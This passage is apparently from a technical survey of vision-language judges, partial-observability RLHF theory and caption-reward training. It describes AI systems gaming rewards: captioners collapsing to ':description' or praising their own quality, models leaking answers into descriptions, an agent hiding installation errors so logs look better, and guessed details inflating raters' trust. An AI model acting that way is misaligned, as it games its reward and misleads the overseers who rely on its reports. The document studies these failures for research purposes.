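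The zero may also be partly due to how the VGS is calculated. GEDR counts any difference between two scores, whereas the VGS counts a change only when the score crosses the threshold between accepting and rejecting. Khanbayov and Kurban found that this threshold hid some changes in the scores on ScienceQA. Some edits may therefore have changed Llama-3.2-Vision's scores, but by too little to change the verdict.

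A high GEDR doesn't rule out every problem with a judge either. Under this argument, an edit counts as missed both when the judge fails to perceive it and when the judge perceives it but gives more weight to a language prior. In the second case, the judge isn't image-blind, but it could still go wrong whenever an image contradicts what it expects, which is when a judge that can see the image is most needed.

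Neither score predicted how often a judge chose a visually wrong answer from a set of candidates. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose one 11% of the time and Llama-3.2-Vision 71%. VisualPRM-8B, which had the second-highest VGS, chose one 42% of the time. With so few judges, a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed.

Most of the judges were also a generation old, and the researchers had seen that GEDR tended to exceed VGS before they worked out why. To test their explanation, they predicted the same pattern for a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before running it. The prediction held on all four datasets, but on ChartQA the judge's VGS was 0.04 and its GEDR only 0.21, so neither score is evidence that it used the image there.

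### Preferring the more informative answer

Judges often have to choose between two answers that differ in many ways, whereas T and F differ in a single claim. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that the image adds under 5% to accuracy on VL-RewardBench. The small gain is notable because *VL-RewardBench* (2024) chose challenging cases and complex reasoning tasks rather than easy ones that any judge could settle from the text.

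Zou and colleagues trace the problem to *informativeness bias*. Judges tend to favour the answer with more information, even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image. For the photograph of people loading an SUV, a judge with this bias might prefer a detailed account of a family packing in their driveway to the short answer "in an underground garage". Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that some judges strongly preferred the longer of two responses with the same meaning.

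Khanbayov and Kurban object that comparing accuracy with and without the image does not separate a judge's reaction to a missing image from its use of the image's contents. The size of the gain is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of grounding. The practical concern remains, because a judge that is nearly as accurate without the image is getting most of its accuracy from the text.

Tests with known errors support the same conclusion. *Seeing Isn't Believing* tested four vision-language models as judges on more than 4,000 outputs that researchers had deliberately made worse in 40 ways. In some cases, the judges missed more than half of the errors. They had particular trouble with small errors in how objects were combined or positioned, and often failed to penalise invented content that contradicted the image. The judges did better when comparing two outputs than when scoring one, but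 they still missed errors.

### Correcting or describing before judging

One remedy, Zou and colleagues' BIRCH, has the judge first correct whatever in the candidate answers conflicts with the image, then compare the original answers with the corrected version. An answer full of wrong details should lose its advantage, because the corrected version no longer contains them. BIRCH reduced informativeness bias by up to 17% and improved performance by up to 9.8%. Those are the best results across several models and benchmarks, so typical gains were presumably smaller. The method would not help if the judge misread the image, because the judge makes the corrections itself.

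*MJ1* has the judge describe the images first, then list the claims in each response, check every claim against its description, evaluate the responses and give the scores. The description comes first because models attend less to the image as they write more text, and an ordinary judge gives its score at the end.

Asking for this order improved an untrained model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, from 62.4% to 66.2% on judging image edits and from 53.4% to 55.1% on judging visual reasoning. Each test had 500 examples, so chance could move a score by about two points in either direction, and the smaller gain may not be real.

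Training produced a much better judge. The developers rewarded the model for choosing the better response and for using the required format. Because it had been picking the first response about twice as often as the second, they also swapped the two responses and rewarded it for still preferring the same one. The trained model reached 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, slightly above leading proprietary models that are much larger. It was also trained on examples of good reasoning, so the result does not show how much the written observations contributed.

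The judge's observations can be wrong. The responses are already in its input when it describes the image, so they may influence what it reports seeing. The swap test would not detect this, because the model keeps its original observations and rewrites only the evaluation and scores. *MJ1* acknowledges that a judge could in principle pass by writing a consistent account that has nothing to do with the image. The reward for choosing the better response discourages this, but only on examples where the judge can't identify that response from the text alone.

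## The theory of feedback from evaluators who see part of the evidence

When a judge rewards answers that merely read well, training produces more of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically for human evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. Its examples involve software logs, but its definitions also fit a rater who reads a description without seeing the photograph.

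### What training maximises

The theory concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a program infers from their choices how much they value each output, and training pushes the system towards outputs with a high inferred value.

The system follows a *policy* π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the world. Running the policy produces a *trajectory* s, the sequence of states that occurs. Each trajectory has a *return* G(s), the total reward it is worth to the person. The true objective is the average return over the trajectories that the policy produces:

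J(π) = E[G(s)]

The rater doesn't see s. They see an observation O(s), such as a log file or a written description, and form a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that trajectory s′ lies behind it. They then value the observation at its expected return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

When comparing two trajectories, the rater prefers s₁ to s₂ with probability σ(β(G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the positive number β sets how consistently the rater picks the option they value more. Researchers call such a rater *Boltzmann rational*.

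Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. Given enough comparisons, the program can estimate the choice probabilities, invert σ and recover the differences in value between trajectories. But those are differences in G_obs, and the program treats them as differences in G. Training therefore maximises

J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(s)]

which measures how good the trajectories look to the rater.

### A photograph with a blurred number plate

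Suppose a model describes a photograph of people loading a car in an underground garage. The number plate is too blurred to read, and the rater receives only the description. The model has three choices:

- It can report what it sees, which is worth 6 to the rater.
- It can hedge, for example by mentioning "a vehicle, perhaps indoors". This is too vague to be wrong and is worth 4.
- It can report the garage and add that the car has Texas plates. The extra detail adds 4 if it is right and subtracts 6 if it is wrong, so the description is worth 10 or 0.

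The model's guesses about plates are right 20% of the time. The rater trusts the model about the garage and assumes that a model which names a state has read the plate, so they think the detail is right with probability 0.8. For the third choice,

J = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

J_obs = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes with two quantities, the *overestimation error* E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and the *underestimation error* E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). The guess is wrong 80% of the time, and the rater then overvalues the description by 8. When the guess is right, the rater undervalues the description by 2.

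| Choice | J | J_obs | Average E⁺ | Average E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what is visible | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Add the number plate | 2 | 8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

With β = 1, this rater prefers the description with the plate to the plain report 88% of the time. A rater who could see that the plate was wrong would prefer that description about once in 400 comparisons. Training on the first rater's choices leads the model to include plates in its descriptions, which is the worst of its three options.

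G_obs depends only on the text here, so a model that wrote the same sentence without receiving the photograph would also earn 8. For the same reason, a judge that sees only the question favours the usual colour of bananas.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy. It shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower, so the rater sees good behaviour more accurately but the real value falls. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan.

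According to the main theorem, if a policy π* is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and a policy π_obs is optimal for J_obs but not for J, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. On any trajectory at least one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over the trajectories of a policy, and writing Ē for an average error, gives

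Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side, J_obs − J, increases. The left-hand side, Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, must then increase too, so Ē⁺ rises, Ē⁻ falls, or both. A rise in Ē⁺ along with J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ along with J is overjustification.

In the example, J_obs − J rises from 0 for the plain report to 6 for the description with the plate. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls this difference the *evaluation error*. In its version of the theorem, an inferior policy can look optimal only if its evaluation error grows by enough to offset the true return it loses. Here the error grows by 6 and the true return falls by 4, so J_obs is 2 higher for the description with the plate.

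A sceptical rater produces the other failure, overjustification, in which the model gives up useful content to avoid the rater's doubt. Suppose the rater thinks a plain report has a 0.6 probability of being accurate and a description with a plate has a 0.3 probability of being accurate throughout, and an inaccurate description of either sort is worth 0. J_obs is then 3.6 for the plain report, 3 for the description with a plate and 4 for the hedge, so training leads the model to hedge. Compared with the plain report, the value of its descriptions falls from 6 to 4, and the average underestimation error falls from 2.4 to 0.

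The rater's beliefs don't have to be accurate for training to go well. If the rater believes a plain report with probability r and a description with a plate with probability q, the plain report scores highest whenever 6r is larger than both 4 and 10q. If r is 90%, this holds for any q below 54%, even though the true probability of the plate is 20%. The theorem doesn't cover such cases, because the same policy is then optimal for both objectives.

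### The software example

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The agent can install CUDA normally or in a way that hides error messages, and the rater reads only the log. If hiding a failure lowers the return by 1 point, the returns are 11 for success, −4 for a visible failure, −5 for a hidden one and 1 for stopping after the drivers.

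If the installation succeeds half the time, the normal attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 and the attempt that hides errors is worth 3. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it stopped early. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, they value such a log at −2, so J_obs for hiding errors is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors. With these numbers, it stops favouring this only when the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6.

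High suspicion also causes problems when the installation rarely works. With a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which gives a return of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure would value that behaviour at −4.4. Training instead leads the agent to attempt the installation with full logging, mainly because its failures are then visible. That behaviour is worth −2.5.

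### What the model assumes about the rater

The belief B can be any probability distribution, rational or not. It depends on what the rater observes, but not on the policy that produced those observations. This independence from the policy matters because Lang and colleagues also prove that if the rater knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, J_obs would equal J, even if the rater observed nothing. In the photograph example, such a rater would know that the model guesses plates correctly 20% of the time and would value the description at 2.

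The paper calls this case unrealistic. Training also changes the model, so a belief that was accurate for an early version may be wrong for a later one. A rater who trusted the model's plate readings when it named only legible plates could easily keep trusting them after it began to guess. Real raters may learn from errors that someone points out to them, but the theory's rater never changes.

The theorem also assumes that observations are deterministic and depend only on the state of the world. In the photograph example, the finished description must therefore count as part of the state, as the log does in the paper. The proof still works because it depends only on the values of G and G_obs for each trajectory. If observations are random, the argument that standard RLHF recovers G_obs no longer holds.

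Lang and colleagues exclude the case in which a system directly influences what people observe by telling them the results of its actions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a broader model, a game between a person and an AI assistant in which the person's observations can depend on what both of them do. This game seems closer to the situation of a rater who learns about a photograph only from the model under evaluation.

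People are not Boltzmann rational either. The paper defends the assumption as optimistic, on the grounds that real raters would probably cause problems at least as bad. One of its examples supports this view. In that example, two outcomes look identical to the rater, and no pattern of preferences can lead training to the best action.

### When the true values can be recovered

Standard RLHF fails partly because it uses the wrong model of the rater. If the developers instead know the rater's belief B exactly and account for it, they can infer from the rater's choices the expected return of every observation, up to a constant. The question is then whether this determines G.

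In the photograph example it does not. Let x be the value of the description when the plate is right and y its value when the plate is wrong. With the plain report fixed at 6, the feedback shows only that

0.8x + 0.2y = 8

The true values, x = 10 and y = 0, satisfy this equation. So do x = 8 and y = 8, which would mean that the rater doesn't care about the plate, and x = 0 and y = 40, which would mean that they want it to be wrong. Raters with any of these values would make the same choices, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. Training on the third pair of values would reward answers that get the plate wrong.

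Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity* and characterise it as

ker B ∩ im Γ

The first part, the kernel of B, contains every change to the returns that leaves the rater's valuation of every observation the same. Lowering x by 2 and raising y by 8 is one such change, because 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0. The second part, the image of Γ, contains the returns that can result from assigning rewards to individual states. The feedback determines G up to a constant exactly when zero is the only element in both sets.

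The second part helps because the same states appear in many trajectories. In a variant of the software example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and a silent log could mean success or no attempt. That uncertainty alone would leave the values of the two trajectories undetermined, but their returns are sums of state rewards that the other trajectories determine, so no ambiguity remains. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The feedback is therefore consistent with a reward function that gives a huge bonus to success with error messages switched off, and an agent trained on that function would hide its failures.

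Knowing the evaluators' beliefs therefore doesn't guarantee safety. In one of the paper's examples, some return functions fit the feedback perfectly but lead to worse policies than the one that maximises J_obs.

The researchers tried the correction on the two software examples in four settings, with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy every time, while the corrected version found the best policy in three of the four. Ambiguity caused the one failure. It also remained in one of the successes, which the researchers attributed to luck. These problems have only a handful of states, so the results show that the correction can work when the rater's beliefs are known, but they provide little evidence about human raters.

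### Modelling beliefs about features

Nobody can write down a person's probability for every possible sequence of states, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of *features*, high-level properties the person cares about. One motivating case is a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers knew these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could credit the approval to grasping and reward that instead.

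Each trajectory has a vector λ of true feature strengths. Each observation o has a vector ε(o) of the feature strengths the person believes are present. The person assigns a fixed value to each feature, and returns are sums of these values weighted by the strengths.

In the photograph example, let the features be "true extra detail", with value a, and "false extra detail", with value b. The rater gives the plate a probability of 0.8, and feedback shows that it raises the description's value by 2. Suppose the model also names the brand of a suitcase, the rater gives this a probability of 0.5, and feedback shows that it lowers the value by 1. Then

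0.8a + 0.2b = 2

0.5a + 0.5b = −1

and the solution is a = 4 and b = −6, the true values. This works because the rater trusts the two claims to different degrees. If they gave both a probability of 0.8, the second equation would repeat the first.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when it leaves no ambiguity, and they prove that it is complete if every true feature vector λ is a weighted sum of the believed vectors ε(o), where the weights may be negative. In the example, a certainly true detail, (1, 0), equals 5/3 of the vector for the plate, (0.8, 0.2), minus 2/3 of the vector for the suitcase, (0.5, 0.5). This assumes that every false detail is equally bad, which is doubtful because a wrong plate could matter more to someone than a wrong suitcase.

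The framework also covers an evaluator who sees all the evidence but lacks skill. Someone who reads an entire mathematical proof may still misjudge whether it is correct, so ε can differ from λ even with full access.

Errors in the assumed beliefs also affect recovery. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but the size of the effect depends on B. Suppose the developers think the rater's confidence in plates is 0.75 when it is really 0.8. They would infer a = 5 and b = −7, and would still correctly conclude that the model shouldn't guess. But if the rater's confidence in the suitcase were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same mistake about plates would give a = 7 and b = −13. The inference is more sensitive to errors when the rater's beliefs differ little from claim to claim. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under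 Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a wrong model of the environment distorts the assumed beliefs and therefore the learned reward.

### Where the beliefs would come from

In practice, it is hard to find out what the rater believes, because preferences alone don't reveal it. Suppose the description with the plate is worth 10 if the plate is right. A rater who values it at 8 may be 80% sure of the plate and think a wrong one makes the description worthless. Or they may be only 50% sure and think a wrong plate still leaves it worth 6, because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 is also 8. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in 2018 that one cannot learn both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions.

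Lang and Forré acknowledge a version of this problem. A belief model can always fit the feedback by using a single feature called "goodness", but specifying that model would require already knowing the evaluator's values. Their approach is useful only if the evaluator's beliefs are easier to work out than the evaluator's values.

Lang and Forré propose relaxing the requirement by using a substitute for the true model. The substitute *covers* the true model if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. If it is also complete, it can replace the true model when inferring the returns. Coverage holds when a linear map translates the substitute's features into the person's features in a way that matches the person's beliefs about observations. Researchers have found that linear maps can translate the internal representations of language models into concepts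 that people understand, so Lang and Forré suggest adapting a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model) to build the substitute. They call this proposal preliminary and did not test it.

It may often be simpler to show some raters the evidence. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive judgements based on full observations with many cheap ones based on partial observations. For photographs, even the fully informed judgements are cheap, since the rater only has to look at the image. In the example, a few comparisons by raters who can see the plate, or who have the true registration, would establish that y is 0.

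They also suggest letting the person question the system about what it observed. The difficulty is rewarding the system for honest answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent will give the evaluator's mistaken answer if training rewards answers that match the evaluator's and the agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes. An evaluator who was always right about everything the agent might be asked would avoid this, but a rater without the photograph will not always be right.

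### Objections to the framework

One objection is that the central result is nearly obvious, because if two outcomes of different value produce the same observation, no reward based on that observation can favour the better one. The theorem also classifies what goes wrong, but this follows from simple arithmetic on J and J_obs. The theorem does not show how large the errors will be or how often the two optimal policies will differ, and both depend on the beliefs of actual raters.

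The word "deceptive" is also disputable. The definition requires only that the rater's overestimation and J_obs both increase, so a model that guesses number plates counts as deceptive even if nothing in it represents the rater's beliefs. Other researchers, whom Lang and colleagues cite, make intention part of the definition. With or without intention, the false belief harms a developer deciding whether to trust the descriptions, though a model that intended it might be harder to correct.

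Overestimation is not a reliable sign of a bad policy either. The paper gives some examples in which evaluators underestimate a suboptimal policy and others in which they overestimate the optimal one. An auditor who found that raters overvalued a model's descriptions would still need to compare them with those a better policy would have written.

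## Training with a reader that cannot see the image

A reward can also come from a language model that never receives the image. A vision-language model writes a caption, the language model tries to answer a question about the image from that caption, and training makes the more useful captions more likely. (A related method is to fine-tune on the verdicts that a text-only judge reaches after a debate.) These systems differ mainly in how they tie the score to the image. One early method didn't tie it to the image at all, while later ones compare the language model's answer with a stored answer from a person or model that saw the image.

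### Rewarding the reader's confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Visual Question Answering with Language Model Feedback*, trained a captioning model called BLIP to help a language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, answer questions that need outside knowledge. The language model stayed fixed throughout. The researchers had 1,000 pairs of images and questions for training but used no answers, so they could not reward correctness. They rewarded the reader's confidence instead:

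r(q, z) = p(ŷ | q, z)

Here q is the question, z is the caption, and ŷ is the answer that the reader considers most likely. They also tried a reward in which the reader rated how closely the caption related to the question.

With BLIP's original captions, the reader scored 38.5 on OK-VQA and 35.1 on A-OKVQA, two benchmarks of such questions. After BLIP was trained on the confidence reward, the reader scored 40.3 and 37.9. Three smaller readers gained less than 1.3 points on each benchmark, except for one that scored slightly lower on OK-VQA.

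The method can work because a caption with the relevant detail usually makes the reader more certain. Du and colleagues found that answers with higher probability tended to be more accurate. But a false caption can make the reader certain too. Suppose a photograph shows a green banana on a plate, the question is what colour the banana is, and the reader responds to three captions as follows.

| Caption | Reader's answer | Reward |
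|---|---|---|
| A banana on a plate | yellow | 0.80 |
| A yellow banana on a plate | yellow | 0.95 |
| A greenish banana on a plate | green | 0.70 |

The reward is highest for the only false caption and lowest for the only caption that leads to the right answer. Because the reward does not depend on the photograph, more training on it cannot correct the mistake.

Du and colleagues recognized that the reader might be guessing, for instance by answering "chocolate" to a question about doughnuts because the two words often occur together. They read the captions for 100 questions that the reader had answered correctly and found only six that were irrelevant to the question. This is reassuring about the correct answers, but the sample excluded confident wrong answers, which are the cases where the confidence reward does harm. They also warn that training on a language model's feedback may amplify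 that model's biases.

After training, the captions were longer and more detailed, but sometimes ungrammatical or incomplete. The reward depends only on how useful a caption is to FLAN-T5-XXL, which can apparently use captions with broken sentences.

### Rewarding correct answers

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, anchor the reward to stored answers. Their captioning model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, receives an image and an instruction to describe it, and writes several captions. A small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then answers multiple-choice questions about the image from each caption. If the caption mentions a "red frisbee", for example, the reader can say what colour the frisbee is. The reward for a caption c is the share of N answers that match the stored ones:

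R(c) = (1/N) Σₖ 1[reader's answer to question k from c = stored answer k]

A caption that leads to six correct answers out of eight gets a reward of 0.75. Training then applies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to the captions for each image.

The reader has its own weaknesses, such as favoring certain option positions. Xing and colleagues therefore shuffle the options each time and average over several draws from the image's questions. The trained model averaged 47.3% across five benchmarks with one draw per caption and 48.4% with four. Eight draws brought no further gain.

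The number of different questions per image mattered less. In an experiment with 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average from 40.6% to 48.0%, and two or three questions raised it to 48.5%. The captioning model writes its caption without access to the question, so it does best by describing what questions are usually about, and it can learn that from one question on each of many images.

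### Filtering the questions

The reward is weak evidence of a caption's quality if the reader can answer the question without the caption. When every caption in a group earns 1 because the reader can infer the answer from the question alone, GRPO does not favor any of them.

Xing and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, write five questions with answers for each image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then answered each question four times with the image and four times without it, with the options shuffled. They kept the questions that the smaller model usually got right with the image and wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images with questions.

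To test the filter, Xing and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 retained examples and another on 20,000 discarded ones. The second model scored 1.1 points lower on average, but still much higher than the untrained model. They attribute the small difference to their strict criteria, which also removed questions that leaked very little. The discarded set may also contain questions that the filtering model got wrong even with the image, so leakage might not explain the whole gap.

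The filter keeps only details that a 3-billion-parameter model can already see, so the reward probably leaves out fine details that this model misses. It also removes many wrong stored answers, since the small model has to agree with the large one. But the two models belong to the same family, and if both make the same mistake, the filter would keep it as a "correct" answer.

### What the training achieved

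Xing and colleagues tested the captions with Prism, a framework in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from a caption. The table shows accuracy on InfoVQA, a benchmark about infographics, and average accuracy over 11 benchmarks.

| Captioning model | InfoVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 40.2 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 56.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 60.8 | 48.3 |
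| 3B, rewarded by UnifiedReward | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| 3B, rewarded by Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.3 | 42.5 |
| 3B, trained with CapRL | 64.8 | 48.3 |

CapRL made the smallest model perform as well as one 24 times its size, but on a test that closely resembles the training reward. In both, a text-only model answers multiple-choice or similar questions from the caption, and the reader in the test was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. The table therefore shows that CapRL improved what it rewards, including on benchmarks it did not train on, but provides little evidence about details the questions don't cover.

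In a second, more independent experiment, the researchers used the trained model to caption millions of images, trained new vision-language models on the captions, and tested those models on questions about images they could see. One architecture averaged 55.5% over 12 benchmarks without this extra training, 57.1% with a million captions from DenseFusion, an existing dataset, and 59.7% with a million CapRL captions. The gain over DenseFusion seems to come from the captions rather than better images, because the average was 59.9% when CapRL recaptioned the DenseFusion images.

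### Rewards from models that see the image

The table also includes two models trained on scores from judges that received the image, and both did worse than CapRL. UnifiedReward, a specialised reward model, was trained on short captions and gave them higher scores. Captions became shorter during training until the captioning model wrote only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave higher scores to long captions, and the model trained on its scores learned to write long passages with little connection to the image, including repeated claims that its caption was of high quality.

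This is *reward hacking*, in which training finds outputs that score well because of flaws in the reward. A reader that answers multiple-choice questions is harder to exploit this way, because praise for the caption doesn't help it choose an option. The comparison covers only two judges of about 3 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might have done better.

In 2023, Sun and colleagues tried to curb reward hacking with text in LLaVA-RLHF, an early system that trained a vision-language model with human feedback. They gave the reward model image captions and the correct options from multiple-choice questions so that it could check responses against facts. CapRL uses stored answers for the same purpose, but no judge rates the caption as a whole. In LLaVA-RLHF, an invented detail could still have raised a response's reward if neither the captions nor the options mentioned it.

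### Video and the length of captions

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video. It added questions about when events happen, such as the moment a man first opens a blue door, and a small reward for valid timestamps in chronological order. The model trained on still images first, then on short clips.

This training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average Prism score on video benchmarks from 41.2% to 47.5%, above the 46.0% of the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B. The gains were largest for questions about time. A model rewarded by a judge that could see the video reached 44.7%.

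The question-answering reward also encourages padding, because a longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to any given question. Captions grew during training until the length limit cut off more than 30% of them. Yang and colleagues added a length reward that stays at 1 up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. Caption length then stabilized, and performance on video benchmarks was about the same as without the length reward.

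The limit addresses runaway length rather than accuracy. 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 words of English, which leaves plenty of room for invented details.

### One model as writer and reader

In CapRL, the model that writes the caption doesn't know the question, and a different model reads the caption. In two other methods from 2025, a single model is given the question, writes the caption and reads it. These methods are meant to make a vision-language model use the image when it answers a question, and the caption is a step towards the answer.

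Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, began with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-3B for correct final answers in the right format. The model learned to write short, empty reasoning that was good enough for easy training questions. On MMBench, a general test, its accuracy fell from 82.1% before training to 78.6%. The researchers then required the model to write a detailed description first, followed by its reasoning and its answer. The language part of the same model tries to answer the question from the description alone, and the total reward is

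R = r_a + r_f + 0.1 · r_c

where r_a rewards a correct final answer, r_f the correct format, and r_c a correct answer from the description.

One test question was how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes, based on a stem-and-leaf plot of boxes per shipment. The model trained only on answers gave the answer one. The model trained with the description reward listed all 11 values in the plot and gave the correct answer, zero. A reader without the plot could have answered the question from that list.

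After training on about 273,000 questions, Visionary-R1 scored 84.1% on MMBench and 69.4% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, up from 61.5% on MathVista before training. Much of the improvement seems to come from having the model describe the image, even without a reward for the description. In a smaller experiment on MMStar, a test of perception and reasoning, ordinary GRPO scored 54.2%. Adding the description raised the score to 60.4%, and rewarding the description raised it to 62.9%.

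A model that knows the question can earn r_c by putting the answer in the description. Something close to this happened when Xia and colleagues used a weak penalty for drifting from the original model. The trained model wrote a short chain of reasoning in place of the description and left the reasoning section empty. With a stronger fixed penalty, it collapsed into long, meaningless text. Starting with a strong penalty and gradually weakening it avoided both problems.

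The reader's prompt also tells it to return "Hacking Sample" if the description contains answers, explanations or words such as "therefore". This should catch "the answer is zero", but "the plot contains no shipment of 56 boxes" gives the same answer in a purely descriptive sentence. If the model has guessed the answer, the description can pass the guess to the reader, and r_c then measures the same thing as r_a.

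Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) call their version, *Vision-SR1*, self-rewarding because the model's own second attempt at the question determines the reward. In the first pass, the model receives the image and question and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. In the second, it receives only the question and the description. If it reaches the stored answer again, it receives the visual reward for the description.

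Adding the two rewards together would give the same total to a response with a correct answer and an inadequate description as to one with a wrong answer and an adequate description. Li and colleagues therefore compute a separate advantage for each reward and combine them only when updating the model. Their method needs no additional reward model, but the second pass slows training. Twenty steps on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 for ordinary GRPO.

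They call a description faithful if the second pass gives the correct answer, which is too generous. Their training data include the yes/no questions of VQA-RAD, on which even an empty description would often earn the reward by luck. Xia and colleagues did not filter their 11 datasets, so their description reward has the same weakness. The filter in CapRL addresses this weakness more directly, but its questions, too, cover only part of what a caption says.

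### Details that nobody asks about

For the photograph of people loading an SUV, the stored questions might ask where the people are and what they are doing. One caption says that they are loading luggage into a car in an underground garage. Another says the same but adds that a child in a red coat is waiting beside them, though the picture shows no child. The reader answers both questions correctly from either caption, so both captions earn 1.

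The reward measures whether a caption contains enough information to answer the questions, so a false detail lowers it only if a question depends on that detail. CapRL's published examples probably include a case of this. Xing and colleagues present its caption of an infographic about American Olympians in 2012 as comprehensive and accurate. In the caption, the footballer Hope Solo has a bronze medal, but her team won gold. The infographic ranks athletes by their influence on social media, so the model seems to have mistaken third place in that ranking for a medal.

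The reward can also encourage guesses about details that questions do cover. Let a be the probability that a question asks about a detail, p the probability that the captioning model would state it correctly, and g the probability that the reader would choose the right option if the caption did not mention it. If the reader believes the caption, stating the detail changes the expected reward by

a · (p − g)

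Suppose the number plate is blurred, the model would name the right state 40% of the time, and one question in ten asks about the state. With four options, the reader's chance of guessing correctly, g, is about 0.25, so naming a state raises the model's expected reward by 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.015, even though the model will usually be wrong. Saying that the plate is illegible earns nothing extra, because the reader still has to guess. Filtering the questions slightly strengthens this incentive, because it keeps those that are hard to answer blind and so lowers g.

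The same reward does favour accurate reading where the plate is legible, because a caption with the right state scores higher than one with the wrong state whenever a question asks about it. Training is therefore likely to add many correct details along with some false ones. If people then trust the fuller captions, the false details produce deceptive inflation.

Yang and colleagues' measurements fit this expectation. On HAT, an image captioning benchmark, CapRL++ raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's coverage of the image from 59.3 to 73.7, above the 72-billion-parameter model's 69.7. Factuality rose only from 79.3 to 80.5, still below the larger model's 83.8. On video, the trained model covered much more of the reference descriptions (recall), but a smaller share of its claims matched those descriptions (precision).

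| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

The percentages understate the growth in unmatched claims, because the captions also made more claims overall. For objects in CaReBench, captions made about 0.25 unmatched claims per matched claim before training and 0.42 afterwards. If the number of matched claims grew in proportion to recall, each caption contained about three times as many unmatched claims as before.

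Yang and colleagues acknowledge that longer captions bring occasional hallucinations, but add that many unmatched claims may be true details missing from the references. A strict judge faces this coverage problem with any reference. It probably explains part of the fall in precision, especially on CaReBench. It is a weaker explanation for Dream-1K, where precision still fell by seven points even though the researchers used denser references and relaxed the matching for plausible details that the original references lacked. Relaxed matching can also let through invented details that sound plausible, so the true fall could be larger or smaller. People would have to watch the videos and check a sample of the unmatched claims to find out.

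*CCCaption* (2026) addresses this problem by giving separate rewards for completeness and correctness. In the number-plate example, even a small correctness penalty would discourage the guess. If each false claim is penalized by λ, the guess has an expected penalty of 0.6λ, which exceeds the gain of 0.015 once λ is above 0.025. For details that no question covers, any penalty would discourage a false claim.

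The text-only reader can't establish which claims are false, so a correctness reward needs either a reference that covers the claim or a model that looks at the image. A model with the image may still accept a false claim because it sounds plausible, as many of the judges Cai and colleagues tested did. Checking one short claim at a time should be easier than grading a whole caption, since the checker doesn't have to read the persuasive text around it, but the reward would still depend on how well the model uses the image.

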